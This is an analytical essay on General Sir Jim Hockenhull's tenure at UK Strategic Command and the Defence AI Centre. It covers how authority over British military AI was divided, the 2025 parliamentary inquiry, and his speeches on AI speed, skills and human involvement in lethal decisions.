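# General Sir Jim Hockenhull, the Defence AI Centre and UK Strategic Command

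## Hockenhull, Strategic Command and the Defence AI Centre

General Sir Jim Hockenhull is a retired British Army officer who led UK Strategic Command and its successor from May 2022 to March 2026. Strategic Command was the part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD) that managed what the Navy, Army and Air Force share, including intelligence, special forces, medical care and computer networks. Within it, Defence Digital, the MOD's digital and IT organisation, ran the networks. Defence Digital was also one of three partners in the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), which promotes and supports artificial intelligence projects across the armed forces. So for about three years Hockenhull headed a chain of command that had the DAIC near the bottom. Strategic Command became Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (CSOC) on 1 September 2025, and that year's reforms moved the digital and AI bodies out of it.

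According to his official Ministry of Defence (MOD) biography, *General Sir Jim Hockenhull KBE ADC Gen*, Hockenhull read politics at the University of York, joined the Intelligence Corps in 1986 and spent most of his career in joint posts, including ten years on operational tours. He became Chief of Defence Intelligence in December 2018. When the MOD announced his next promotion in 2022, the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, praised his work on the crisis in Ukraine, where he had declassified intelligence for public release. That May he succeeded General Sir Patrick Sanders at Strategic Command and became a four-star general. The MOD announced his own successor, the Royal Marine Sir Rob Magowan, in December 2025 in *Lieutenant General Sir Rob Magowan appointed new Commander*. Magowan had been deputy commander of Strategic Command from 2020 to 2022.

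### What Strategic Command held

According to *Commander Cyber & Specialist Operations Command*, an encyclopaedia entry on the post, the command began in April 2012 as Joint Forces Command and was renamed Strategic Command in December 2019. Its commander reported to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces. The command's ambition widened with the new name. In *UK Strategic Commander DSEI 2021 Speech*, Sanders (2021) told an arms fair in London that the command had been set up to drive "the Integration and S&T [science and technology] agenda for Defence". Integration means getting forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace to work together, and to work with allies and other government departments. The strategy that Strategic Command published under Sanders describes the command as "Defence's integrator" and lists "Establish Defence AI centre"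 among its key technology activities.

Strategic Command ran functions that the Navy, Army and Air Force all used, but it was not a fourth service. The three services continued to raise and train their own forces. Forces News' *Strategic Command*, a short guide to the organisation, gives defence intelligence as an example of a shared function. The headquarters was at Northwood, in north-west London.

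Hockenhull (2023) gave the best inventory of Strategic Command in *Gen Jim Hockenhull DSEI 2023 Keynote*. He listed intelligence, cyber and special forces, which he said the UK's most important allies recognised as great strengths; the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which manages military operations overseas; Defence Support, the logistics organisation; Defence Medical Services; the overseas bases; and Defence Digital. He also included writing concepts and doctrine and running defence education. This opening list did not name the DAIC separately because it was part of Defence Digital.

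In December 2025, the MOD counted over 22,000 people at 120 sites in CSOC. This was after the reforms, so the figures are only a rough guide to the size of the command Hockenhull took over.

Comparing himself with the heads of the three services, Hockenhull told an interviewer for Forces News' *Sir Jim Hockenhull*, "My function is not to command anything." He said his job was to support people and help them succeed. This was modest, since he had special forces and the operations headquarters under him, but it fairly describes how most of the command related to the rest of defence. The services were its customers, and much of what it produced was useful only if they adopted it.

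### Defence Digital

Defence Digital had a budget of over £2 billion a year and around 2,400 military staff, civil servants and contractors, according to *Defence Digital*, a Ministry of Defence (MOD) page from the years when Charlie Forte led the organisation as Chief Information Officer. It had replaced Information Systems and Services in 2019. It supplied IT to 200,000 users, supported more than 2,000 sites in the UK and abroad, and led on defensive cyber, the protection of the MOD's own networks.

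Most of that is the daily work of a big IT department, and AI came in through a plan to make more use of the data. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Strategy for Defence* (2021) described the department's technology as "too fragmented, fragile, insecure and obsolescent", with data held in silos that others could not easily access. It proposed a "Digital Backbone", a common set of networks, cloud hosting and data standards to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. It also proposed the Digital Foundry, a partnership of software teams that would put the data to use. The MOD planned to spend an extra £1.6 billion on the strategy over ten years, and it placed the new AI centre inside the Foundry.

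The thinking behind the Foundry explains much of the DAIC's later form. In Defence Digital's *Hello World from the Digital Foundry* (2021), the Foundry's head described a study that a team under Robin Riley, of the Defence Digital Service, had begun in late 2020. The team found that software projects did well when small local groups built them in stages alongside their users. But those groups kept meeting obstacles they could not remove alone, such as cloud security policy and slow approvals. They relied too heavily on contractors, and they duplicated common services, which raised costs and made systems harder to connect. The proposed solution was for local teams to keep building software while the centre provided shared platforms, skills and rules. The Foundry's founders took this proposal to four senior people, including Sanders, then Commander of Strategic Command.

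### How the DAIC came about

The prime minister made the first public mention of the centre eighteen months before Hockenhull took up his post. In *PM statement to the House on the Integrated Review*, Johnson (2020) told MPs on 19 November that defence would get an extra £24.1 billion over four years, and promised "a new centre dedicated to Artificial Intelligence". He mentioned it in part of one sentence, between £1.5 billion for military research and a new RAF Space Command, and did not say who would run the centre or what it would do.

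*Unpacking the UK's Newly Announced Centre on Artificial Intelligence*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, described the central difficulty as a choice between letting projects on particular problems come up from below and directing the adoption of AI from above. It also pointed out that the individual services took the lead in deciding how to spend defence money, and that these budget holders might not understand what AI could offer. The new centre would therefore have to persuade people who controlled more money than it did.

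In a speech to a RUSI conference on 26 May 2021, reported by the technology news site The Stack, Sanders said that Strategic Command's part in the coming AI strategy would begin with "the establishment of a Defence AI centre this year", as part of the Foundry. Under the Digital Strategy, published the next day, Defence Digital would lead the work in partnership with two other MOD bodies: the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does the department's research, and Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), which buys and maintains its equipment. The centre's name was not quite settled, since the same document also places an "AI Delivery Centre" at the heart of the Foundry.

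Tom Copinger-Symes, then Director of Military Digitisation, was responsible for this design. His official Ministry of Defence biography, *Lieutenant General Sir Tom Copinger-Symes KCB CBE*, credits him with responsibility for the Digital Strategy and with creating the Backbone, the Foundry and the DAIC. He became deputy commander of Strategic Command in May 2022, the same month Hockenhull arrived. Hockenhull therefore took over the centre with the man who had set it up as his deputy, and Copinger-Symes later answered MPs' questions about it.

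The centre did not open in 2021 as Sanders had said it would. The AI strategy was late too: he had expected it that summer, but the Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 June 2022. At the end of July 2022, Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* announced that the centre was now operational, with Air Commodore David Rowland as its chief. Hockenhull had been in post for less than three months. The centre's place in the Foundry and its main partners had been set out in writing more than a year earlier, so he deserves little credit or blame for the design.

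The DAIC began operating in 2022, but accounts disagree about its age because it was set up gradually. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) gives 2020, the year of Johnson's announcement. The centre's own page, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*, gives 2021 for its establishment, through the government's Integrated Review of foreign and defence policy, and 2022 for the start of operations. A later report in The Stack wrongly traced the first public discussion of the centre to Sanders's speech of May 2021, six months after Johnson's announcement.

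### What the centre was for

The MOD gave the DAIC three tasks, called "champion", "enable" and "innovate". The centre was to champion AI by spreading understanding of it across defence and arguing for its use. It was to enable units to adopt AI without building everything themselves by providing common services, good practice and a pool of experts, which applied the Foundry's reasoning to a single technology. The most ambitious task, innovate, was to develop, deliver and scale up its own AI projects wherever they promised a "breakthrough" in military advantage.

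It was to do this as what the MOD calls a federated organisation, with a core team drawn from Defence Digital's Foundry, the Future Capability Group at DE&S and a division of Dstl. Only the Foundry belonged to Strategic Command. Copinger-Symes nevertheless told MPs in March 2024 that the DAIC "sits with us" because Defence Digital did. His evidence is in the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024), the transcript of a hearing with Copinger-Symes, procurement minister James Cartlidge and Paul Lincoln, the MOD's second permanent secretary.

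The centre's size is hard to establish. The MOD's page on it mentions the core team but gives no headcount or budget, and Defence Digital's £2 billion and 2,400 staff are no guide because the centre drew on only part of that organisation and on two others. There are some hints that it was not big. Its chief was a one-star officer, the lowest of the general and flag ranks. When the sub-committee asked industry witnesses where the DAIC was, they were unsure whether it had a physical presence, and the Defence Committee later recommended that it should have its own premises. Recruitment was slow for at least one post. A written answer of 17 April 2024, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2024), shows the centre still recruiting a lead for AI talent and skills, nearly two years after the AI strategy had made skills a priority. The new lead started in June, according to the follow-up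 from that December, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

### What it produced

The centre's earliest recorded activity was a "Show and Tell" on existing defence AI projects in May 2022, before its official opening. Teams presented work on uncrewed ground vehicles, language software for military problems, and drones that could use AI to approach a target area more covertly. They also compared lessons and looked for chances to work together. The event was a simple form of the "champion" task, and a sensible one, because Riley's study had often found people solving the same problem separately.

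The centre's Defence AI Playbook, published on 1 February 2024, was a more lasting product. It describes problems the MOD was using AI to address, or thought it might. Some are routine, such as predicting when spare parts will fail or searching through documents. Others are closer to the fighting, such as spotting objects in satellite images, analysing radio signals, hunting mines, or carrying supplies over the last mile to troops. The playbook addressed a complaint companies had made to MPs, that they could not tell what the MOD wanted to buy. But it lists uses at different stages, so a system's inclusion is not evidence that it was in service.

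Much of the centre's other work was with industry. It held an event called DAIC Connect to help smaller companies learn how to work with defence. Lincoln told the sub-committee that the centre was in contact with about 500 companies and ran an annual AI Fest, the latest of which had drawn 1,000 delegates from 20 or 30 countries. He also said the festival was in its fifth year, which makes it older than the centre as a working body, so the DAIC seems to have taken over an existing event. The centre also directed developers without access to military data to similar public datasets.

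The MOD's news list for the centre includes AI trials with Australia and the United States under the AUKUS pact, a robot dog hackathon, and an item on whether robot dogs programmed with AI can find hidden explosives. A machine that can find a bomb would spare a soldier the search. But a hackathon is a way to try out ideas quickly, and nothing in the list shows that robot dogs have entered service.

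Companies spoke fairly warmly of the centre. Phil Morris of Palantir, an American software firm that sells to armed forces, told MPs that it had "made significant strides" in its first couple of years, and the trade body techUK thought it communicated the MOD's priorities clearly. Both had an interest in good relations with a possible customer. Systems in daily military use that anyone credits to the DAIC are harder to find. At the hearing in March 2024, Cartlidge described AI that helped to maintain Wildcat helicopters at a naval air base in Somerset, and Lincoln described uncrewed boats hunting mines around Bahrain, but neither credited the centre. The Defence Committee reported in January 2025 that, according to those who gave evidence, few AI applications in defence had got beyond small-scale experiments.

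Three months later, the defence minister Lord Coaker said in a written answer, carried in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), that there were over 400 AI-related projects and programmes, with the DAIC bringing the effort together. His account describes much more activity than the earlier one, but the two are compatible because his figure counts everything under way across the department, at any stage.

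## How authority over military AI was divided, 2022 to 2025

Most of Lord Coaker's 400 projects belonged to bodies other than the DAIC. Under the Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy, the services and other budget holders were responsible for most delivery, and there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Hockenhull ran some of what AI depended on, mainly networks and data, and had a say in whether the services' systems worked together. He did not write AI policy or decide how the Navy, Army and RAF used AI.

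### The line from the DAIC to Hockenhull

On paper, the DAIC's one-star head came under the Chief Information Officer (CIO), who led Defence Digital, and the CIO came under Hockenhull.

Hockenhull's control of the centre was limited. Two of its three partners, Dstl and DE&S, did not report to him. The CIO had duties to the whole department, including common infrastructure, tools and networks. Digital is one of the MOD's "functions", which are activities that all its organisations should carry out consistently. The House of Commons Defence Committee explained in its 2025 report that the owner of each function reports to the Permanent Secretary, the MOD's most senior civil servant. So when the CIO set a data standard for the Army, the authority probably came from the Permanent Secretary, not Hockenhull.

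Hockenhull oversaw the DAIC as any commander oversees an organisation a few levels below him. He was responsible for how well Defence Digital worked, including its share of the centre. He could presumably press for some projects over others, but only within that share.

It is also unclear how much power the DAIC itself had, and so how much it gave those above it. The strategy describes it as the department's "technical coherence authority", which would set out the standards and tools that AI projects must use. That seems to imply a power to give instructions, but techUK told MPs in 2024 that it did not know whether the centre could require the services to take a particular approach. techUK was also unsure how the DAIC related to the services' own AI centres.

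### Who held the rest

At the hearing of 19 March 2024, Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired the House of Commons Defence Committee's sub-committee, asked who was in charge, Strategic Command or the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), a policy unit in the MOD's head office. Cartlidge replied that the Defence Secretary was ultimately responsible and that Lincoln, as second permanent secretary, was responsible day to day. Lincoln then described the structure beneath him. Neither mentioned Strategic Command in his answer, although Copinger-Symes was sitting beside them.

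Hockenhull was not there. He is not among the eleven people who gave oral evidence to the inquiry, so the account of Strategic Command's part in it is his deputy's. Put together with the 2022 strategy, the evidence gives this division of work:

| Post or body | Part in military AI | Under Hockenhull? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Secretary | Final responsibility | No |
| Second permanent secretary (Lincoln) | Day-to-day responsibility; chaired the AI delivery group | No |
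| DAU | Policy, ethics and limits on risk | No, it reported to Lincoln |
| Deputy chief of the defence staff for military capability (Rob Magowan) | Oversaw the organisations delivering military capability | No |
| Navy, Army and RAF | Their own AI projects | No |
| CIO | Shared networks, tools and infrastructure | Yes, but with duties to the whole MOD |
| DAIC | Technical standards, shared services and joint projects | In part, through Defence Digital |
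| Strategic Command | Making AI work across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace | Yes |

Seniority did not reliably show who made decisions about AI. Magowan, who later succeeded Hockenhull, was a lieutenant general and so junior to him. But he worked in head office and did more than anyone else to hold the military side of Lincoln's AI delivery group together.

The strategy gave Strategic Command one job in policy, which was to lead the more detailed work of applying the MOD's approach to AI ethics, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", among the people who operate military systems. Head office was responsible for the overall policy, including the rules on human involvement in lethal decisions.

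In most other respects, Hockenhull's command was subject to the strategy like the rest of defence. The second permanent secretary and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, were to lead it jointly. They would chair a board that reviewed AI once a year and oversaw an update to the strategy after two years. Every major part of defence had six months to respond formally, and then had to write its own AI plan or cover AI in its other plans. Copinger-Symes told MPs that Strategic Command would probably publish separate approaches for intelligence, digital, logistics and medicine.

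Follow-through on the strategy was poor. Two and a half years after its publication, the Defence Committee found that only the Army had published a full AI strategy of its own. The Navy had written an "adoption roadmap" but kept it private. The strategy was due for a refresh in June 2024, just before a general election, and by the end of the year the new government had not indicated whether it meant to revise it.

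### The case for hub and spoke

Lincoln defended the arrangement as a "hub and spoke" model. The centre set policy and standards, and each large budget holder met its own requirements, as it did for other equipment. Head office held the budget holders to account.

Copinger-Symes gave the better argument for dividing authority. He said useful software comes from putting the coder beside the person who will use it, whether a sailor or an intelligence analyst. People with an urgent job will want to buy their own cloud computing and tools, and he accepted that a good deal of this went on. The department later finds that it has paid for the same cloud service many times over, or bought one dataset from several suppliers. He called it a balance between "moving quickly on your own and going a long way together".

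This is a reasonable way to run a technology with so many uses. A military doctor and a submarine hunter need different software, and a central office would be slow to understand what either needs. But the model only works if the hub can make the spokes use common standards, and the witnesses were much clearer about the spokes' freedom than about the hub's powers. When John Spellar, a Labour member, asked who was pushing each part of the MOD to work out what AI could do for it, Lincoln described the structure again.

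The number of projects made the hub's job harder. The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, said in April 2024 that there were some 250, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). A year later Coaker said there were over 400, though the two ministers may not have counted in the same way.

### The Integration Design Authority

Strategic Command's main answer to this problem was the Integration Design Authority, a body for checking that equipment bought by one service would work with everyone else's. Cartlidge gave the example of drones with AI. If the three services each develop their own, the drones still have to exchange data, which requires common standards and compatible links. Copinger-Symes said the purpose was to move from judging each ship or aircraft separately to judging how whole systems connect.

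Under a new procurement process that began on 8 April 2024, ministers would receive a second opinion on the plan for a major programme at its start, before committing to it. Dstl would advise on whether the technology was viable, and the Integration Design Authority would look at how the programme fitted with the rest of defence. The Authority could also point out chances to use AI that the people writing the requirement had missed. Cartlidge said they might not have the expertise to spot them.

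He called it a "failsafe watchdog" and hoped that it would rarely need to act as one. Hockenhull's organisation could "pronounce" that a programme was not properly integrated with the other services, but none of the witnesses described a power to stop the programme or withhold its funding. Ministers and the MOD's approval committees made those decisions, so the effect of an objection depended on whether they listened. The committees had begun asking programme leaders to explain themselves if their equipment was not ready for AI.

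The authority was also very new. Copinger-Symes said Strategic Command had created it, while Cartlidge said the command was still setting it up. By then, Hockenhull had been in post for nearly two years.

### Finding submarines under AUKUS

Many people were involved in a single use of AI under the AUKUS pact with Australia and the United States. Pillar 2, the pact's second part, covers joint work on advanced technologies. Copinger-Symes told MPs that the most obvious use of AI in it was finding an adversary's submarines. The ocean is very large and the signs of a submarine are few, so the idea is for software to search far more data than people could, fast enough for the result to be useful.

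The Defence Secretary had overall responsibility for the British side of AUKUS. Damian Parmenter, the director general for AUKUS, coordinated the pact as a whole and worked across government, because the Cabinet Office also had an interest. The head of the DAIC, a naval officer, led the AI strand within Pillar 2. She worked with American and Australian counterparts to define the problems the three countries wanted to solve.

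Her software would need data in a form that all three countries could use. Copinger-Symes said "we" worked closely with the Americans on data standards and on the design of databases and cloud services. The 2022 strategy made the CIO responsible for this kind of common infrastructure, which put it inside Hockenhull's command. The aim was to share compatible standards with NATO and with the Five Eyes intelligence partners, which also include Canada and New Zealand. Copinger-Symes admitted that not all of this was in place.

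The three countries were already trying out an AI framework for the P-8, a maritime patrol aircraft that each of them flies. The RAF operates Britain's P-8s, so under hub and spoke it would be responsible for what its crews needed from the software. American arms export rules could have stopped the partners sharing the technology. Those rules were negotiated separately, and the three governments announced a relaxation in August 2024.

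Strategic Command therefore supplied the leader of the AI strand and much of the technical groundwork. This is probably the clearest case of Hockenhull's organisation being central to an important military use of AI. But the pact's coordinator and the service that would fly the aircraft were both outside his command.

Companies found the arrangement hard to follow. The head of the DAIC was already leading the AI part of Britain's AUKUS work, but techUK reported that its members could see no "centre of gravity" for it and that some proposed giving responsibility to Dstl or the DAIC.

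### What the Defence Committee found

The sub-committee held three hearings in February and March 2024, but the July election came before it could report. The new Defence Committee took over the evidence and published its findings on 10 January 2025. Its best-known criticism was of a "say-do gap" between ministers and senior officers, who talked about AI as a transforming technology, and the department, which treated it as a novelty. Keith Dear complained in written evidence that defence leaders seldom said in their speeches what the MOD wanted to achieve or by when. He argued that companies responded with sales pitches because they had no funded requirement to build for.

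Some of the delay was in Hockenhull's own area. In the 2022 strategy, the MOD had promised cloud computing for secret data by the end of that year, and the Committee recorded that it had missed the date. The Committee also found the Digital Backbone behind schedule. Lincoln had given MPs a more favourable account, saying that a secret cloud had been running on the MOD's own premises since early 2023 and that the department was looking for a commercial provider with more advanced tools. He also said the MOD had met 93% of its digital strategy's milestones in the previous year. That figure does not rule out delays in the work that mattered to AI developers, and access to secure computing was among the things companies had requested.

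The Committee concluded that responsibility for AI was too diffuse, and it took the rank of the DAIC's head as a sign of the centre's limited influence. Rank matters in a military organisation, but evidence from the research institute RAND Europe points to a more basic problem, which promoting the head of the DAIC would not by itself have solved. Technical knowledge of AI was concentrated in Dstl and the DAIC, while programme leaders in the services controlled purchasing.

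The Committee also heard that the services sometimes worked separately on similar problems. Presenting the report to MPs for the Committee on 13 January, Lewell-Buck said that leaving each service responsible for its own AI caused confusion and duplication. Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, asked her whether the MOD had specialists able to judge proposals for new weapons. She replied that the sub-committee had not received all the information it wanted and that "we still do not have a clear picture" of the department's work on AI. Responding to her statement, Cartlidge, by then in opposition, called the report excellent, ten months after he had defended the system it criticised.

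The DAIC's location was in doubt because the centre was a partnership spread across its partners' sites. Minto had told the Lords that it drew its experts from Northwood, Bristol and near Salisbury, the homes of Strategic Command, DE&S and Dstl respectively. A company would have had trouble working out where to approach it.

### The recommendations and the reply

Witnesses disagreed about the remedy. Two engineering consultancies, KBR and Frazer-Nash, wanted a senior, named official to coordinate the work. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought an official responsible only for AI would produce "a lot of conferences" and little that worked. He wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to make the services build towards a common plan.

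The Committee sided largely with Stringer. It recommended that the Chief of the Defence Staff, to whom Hockenhull reported, should lead the transformation of the armed forces, with AI as a major part of it. It said Strategic Command should make sure AI developed coherently and worked across the services. Besides getting its own premises, the DAIC should, in the Committee's view, arrange placements with industry so that people could take what they learned back to their own service.

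The Committee recommended a role for Strategic Command that was close to the one it already had under the 2022 strategy. This suggests that MPs had seen little sign of the command performing that role or being allowed to.

The government's reply came out on 4 April 2025 as the Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). Its publication alone does not show that the MOD accepted any of the leadership recommendations. In the narrower field of AI ethics, the department kept responsibility spread across its organisations. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that the department issued more detailed directions on responsible AI in 2024, in a policy document called JSP 936. By the time of that report, each major organisation in the MOD had appointed its own senior officer for responsible AI, according to the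 UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers check that AI systems comply with the department's ethical principles, which is a different job from getting the services to adopt AI or build it together.

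## What Hockenhull said about AI

Keith Dear's complaint about vague speeches by defence leaders applies to most of what Hockenhull said about AI. Hockenhull discussed it in at least three speeches and one interview between 2022 and 2025, usually in a few sentences of a talk about something else. He argued that AI would make people more productive and decisions faster, that it needed good data and skilled recruits, and that commanders had to understand it. He rarely gave numbers or dates, and the clearest exception was a bursary scheme for 100 students.

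### Productivity

Hockenhull built his keynote at the DSEI arms fair in September 2023 around people, partnerships and productivity, and discussed AI under productivity. In three sentences, he presented the DAIC as the means to help deliver the 2022 AI strategy and said he was "certain" that, if defence got this right, AI could raise productivity by moving staff "up the value chain".

The phrase is management language for spending less time on routine work and more on work that needs judgement. A few months later, in an interview published by Forces News as *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound*, he said AI was helping analysts to identify targets with more "pace and accuracy" and moving their analysis up the value chain. Presumably he meant that software could search the satellite images for vehicles while the analyst worked out what the vehicles were doing there.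 Copinger-Symes also expected AI to have its earliest impact in intelligence, because there is so much data to get through.

The claim is plausible but hard to test, since Hockenhull gave no figures for analysts' work before and after AI. Cartlidge accepted at the House of Commons Defence Committee's hearing in March 2024 that not all the results of AI were easy to measure. The best evidence for the department as a whole is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff from the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and four other leaders. It calls for a shift away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI". Some units had surely gained more from AI than that suggests, but nearly three years after the speech, most of the workforce had probably not moved far up the value chain.

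### Data, software and recruits

Hockenhull said more about what AI and other digital tools would need. In the 2023 keynote, he said the future would be "software defined", that value would come from the right software on the right hardware, and that all of this would depend on common access to data. He wanted commanders to test decisions in thousands or millions of simulations before making them. He asked companies not to lock down the MOD's data or their own, and warned against vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot change supplier because nothing else works with what it has already bought.

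Hockenhull also knew that more data could make an analyst's job harder. In a talk to RUSI on 7 November 2022, published as *How open-source intelligence has shaped the Russia-Ukraine war*, he compared intelligence work to a jigsaw. He said that for much of his career he had too few pieces and no lid to the box. Public sources now supplied an almost infinite number of pieces, which could make an almost infinite number of pictures. He said defence had to decide how much automation it needed to find the truth among them.

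The MOD made some progress on sharing data. Lincoln told MPs in 2024 that it was providing developers with over 60 datasets, about a petabyte, and had just begun to do so at higher levels of secrecy. But in the 2026 letter, the MOD's leaders were still promising to speed up work on a "data mesh", a way for different owners to keep their own data while others can find and use it. They also promised to integrate personnel databases, financial data and Office 365. Hockenhull was right that AI depended on shared data and that sharing it would take significant changes of policy. Defence Digital, which had to do much of the work, was part of his command until 2025.

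In his RUSI speech *Leading the cyber and electromagnetic domain* on 15 February 2024, Hockenhull called the contest for digital talent the first battle of the next war and said, "I would assess at the moment that we are losing that battle." The speech does not discuss AI, so his judgement applies to digital and cyber staff in general. Copinger-Symes gave MPs a similar answer about AI the following month. Asked whether defence had the resources and skills to keep up, he said, "The easy answer is no."

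Hockenhull's remedy was to recruit people younger and keep them for less time. He wanted to sponsor sixth-formers and give them a degree while they served, and he expected most to leave for industry by age 25. They could then join the reserves, or come back later at a higher rank. He wanted recruits to do their cyber training before choosing between the Navy, Army, RAF and civil service, and to be paid for their skills rather than their rank. This would be a big change for the armed forces, which normally fill senior ranks by promoting their own junior officers.

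The first step was the bursary scheme, which he announced at DSEI in 2023 as a pilot of 100 places in Lancashire. The county is the future home of the National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations. He hoped to expand the scheme "into the thousands". According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *First Digital and STEM Bursary students graduate*, it began in 2024 and gave 16- to 18-year-olds at four colleges money, mentoring and practical cyber training. The first 100 had finished by April 2025. The ministry's *500 students now learning latest digital and cyber defence skills* reports that the total had reached 500 by January 2026 and that the students' subjects included data science and AI. A quarter of participants had applied to defence science and technology programmes.

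That is decent growth for a small scheme, though well short of thousands. Applicants may also not join, and students of this age will not fill a shortage of experienced AI engineers for years. A second scheme, which put recruits into cyber jobs after short basic training, worked faster. Hockenhull described it after he left the Army, in a summer 2026 interview with The Record, *Britain's next war won't be an away game*. The first group of about 40 joined in August and graduated in November, and only one dropped out. He no longer said that defence was losing the battle for talent, but called it "still a work in progress".

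### Speed

In the 2022 talk, during his first year in the job, Hockenhull said Ukraine was using AI with commercial software to increase "the speed of action". He described a cycle in which an army understands its surroundings, decides, acts and learns from the result, and he thought whoever learned fastest would win.

Hockenhull (2025) put it more strongly in *General Sir Jim Hockenhull's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech*, telling the arms fair in September that drones, AI and autonomy were no longer emerging technologies: "They are in the fight today." He said defence had to make and carry out decisions "much, much faster and at greater scale than ever before", and that AI would help it do so, including through the planned Digital Targeting Web. He did not mention the DAIC, which he had presented two years earlier as the means to deliver the AI strategy.

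He was right that AI was already in use in war. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes American and Israeli forces using AI to identify and select targets in the Iran war that began the following year. It also cites a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026.

There is also a British figure for speed, from the Army rather than Hockenhull's command. ASGARD is an Army system that collects and processes battlefield information to help commanders find targets and coordinate strikes. In June 2026 General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said it had cut the planning cycle for a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, from 72 hours to one. He had expected it only to double the speed of decisions. "I was wrong," he said, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's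 *Я помилявся* (2026). The figure does not show whether the faster plans were as good. Planning for a corps is also a different job from deciding whether to fire at a particular building.

### Understanding a system that helps to kill

Hockenhull named two risks in the Forces News interview. The interview dates from about late January 2024. A photograph taken for it is dated 25 January, and in the first part, *Top UK general says decision to publish Putin's Ukraine invasion plan*, he looks back on the Russian invasion almost two years later.

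Hockenhull saw one risk in adversaries using AI against British capabilities and another in Britain's own use of it. "We make decisions which could involve people being killed," he said, and anyone making such a decision needed "surety" that it was accurate and proper. So when AI entered the chain of decisions, defence had to understand "how the AI is working and what the AI is doing". He added that using AI morally and ethically was fundamentally important.

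The first half of that requirement is very hard to meet if taken literally. Many modern AI systems are neural networks with millions or billions of numerical settings, and even their developers often cannot say exactly why a system produced a particular answer. A commander can still understand such a system in more practical ways.

The most basic requirement is to know how reliable an AI system is. Testers can measure how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one at night, in bad weather or when the enemy is trying to fool it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* takes this approach, defining dependability as how far a user can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly in a given context. A good test score in the desert therefore doesn't show that a system is dependable in a city.

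A commander may also need to check the reasons for proposing a particular target, such as which images and signals led to it and how old they were. According to the allegations that Cole and Wilkinson summarise, the American strike on a school in Iran in 2026 happened after an algorithm identified the target from out-of-date data and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. If the allegations are true, knowing the date of the data might have saved lives, but knowing how the algorithm worked would not have.

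Investigators need a record of what the system received, what it recommended, and who accepted the recommendation. The record comes too late to prevent a first mistake, but it lets them find the cause and hold someone responsible.

In his published speeches and interviews, Hockenhull did not say which of these he meant or how much of any of them would be enough. He may have done so elsewhere. Forces News' *Full in-depth interview with head of Strategic Command* is a video that covers AI. He also spoke for an hour in Washington in April 2024, in the Atlantic Council's *General Jim Hockenhull on an innovative UK Strategic Command* (2024). Defence IQ's conference programme, *General Sir Jim Hockenhull*, billed him to speak on AI and decision-making on 30 April 2025. None of these appears to have a published transcript.

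### How close people should stay

The MOD's own policy, from June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That September, Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, said in a written answer that officials and officers were still exploring how to deliver the policy (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). In its November 2024 rules, the MOD says its policy is based on "meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate involvement.

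Cartlidge explained this to MPs with the example of Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Once the crew switch it on, it can fire without further human approval. He still counted this as human involvement because people had set the limits within which it fires and had chosen to turn it on. He thought the MOD should consider a weapon's whole life, starting with its manufacture.

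Copinger-Symes told the same hearing that when it comes to killing people, "you want to have human involvement quite ...". His view is compatible with Cartlidge's in the case of Phalanx, which mainly shoots at missiles, but the two could differ over a drone that hunts for soldiers. People would have designed and tested the drone, set its limits and launched it. That might be enough human involvement for Cartlidge, but the last human decision could come an hour before the killing. Hockenhull's remarks are closer to those of Copinger-Symes, his deputy, since he was talking about people who make lethal decisions with AI's help. He did not say whether a machine could ever make one alone.

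The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The American wording is a little more exact about what the person has to do, because someone can be involved in a weapon's use without exercising much judgement over it.

### Checking and deciding faster

Hockenhull's demands for surety and speed are hard to reconcile, because every check takes time and he wanted Britain to decide faster than its adversaries. In the 2022 talk, he said defence should worry more about the consequences of moving too slowly than about always complying with "legislative policy". This shows that he leaned towards speed when it conflicted with rules. But he was speaking about intelligence from public sources, where a mistake is usually less serious than in a strike, so it would be unfair to read this as his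 view on weapons.

The MOD responds by doing much of the checking before the fighting starts. Its staff test the system, set its limits and train its users, so that fewer questions remain when there is little time to decide. Cartlidge told MPs that Britain would always comply with international law, but should be wary of "overly restraining" development, because its adversaries might pay less attention to such norms. Lincoln added that Britain was not using AI in its nuclear weapons systems.

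Checking in advance suits Phalanx well, because a missile flying at a ship is easy to distinguish from most other things and the rule for shooting at it can stay the same all day. Checking in advance is much less adequate for a strike in a town, where a building that was a barracks last year may now be a school. No test before the war can settle that, so somebody has to look again at the time. If AI software prepares a plan in one hour instead of 72, commanders can spend some of the time saved on checking it. Whether they do depends on their orders, and an order to go "much, much faster" does not encourage them to check.

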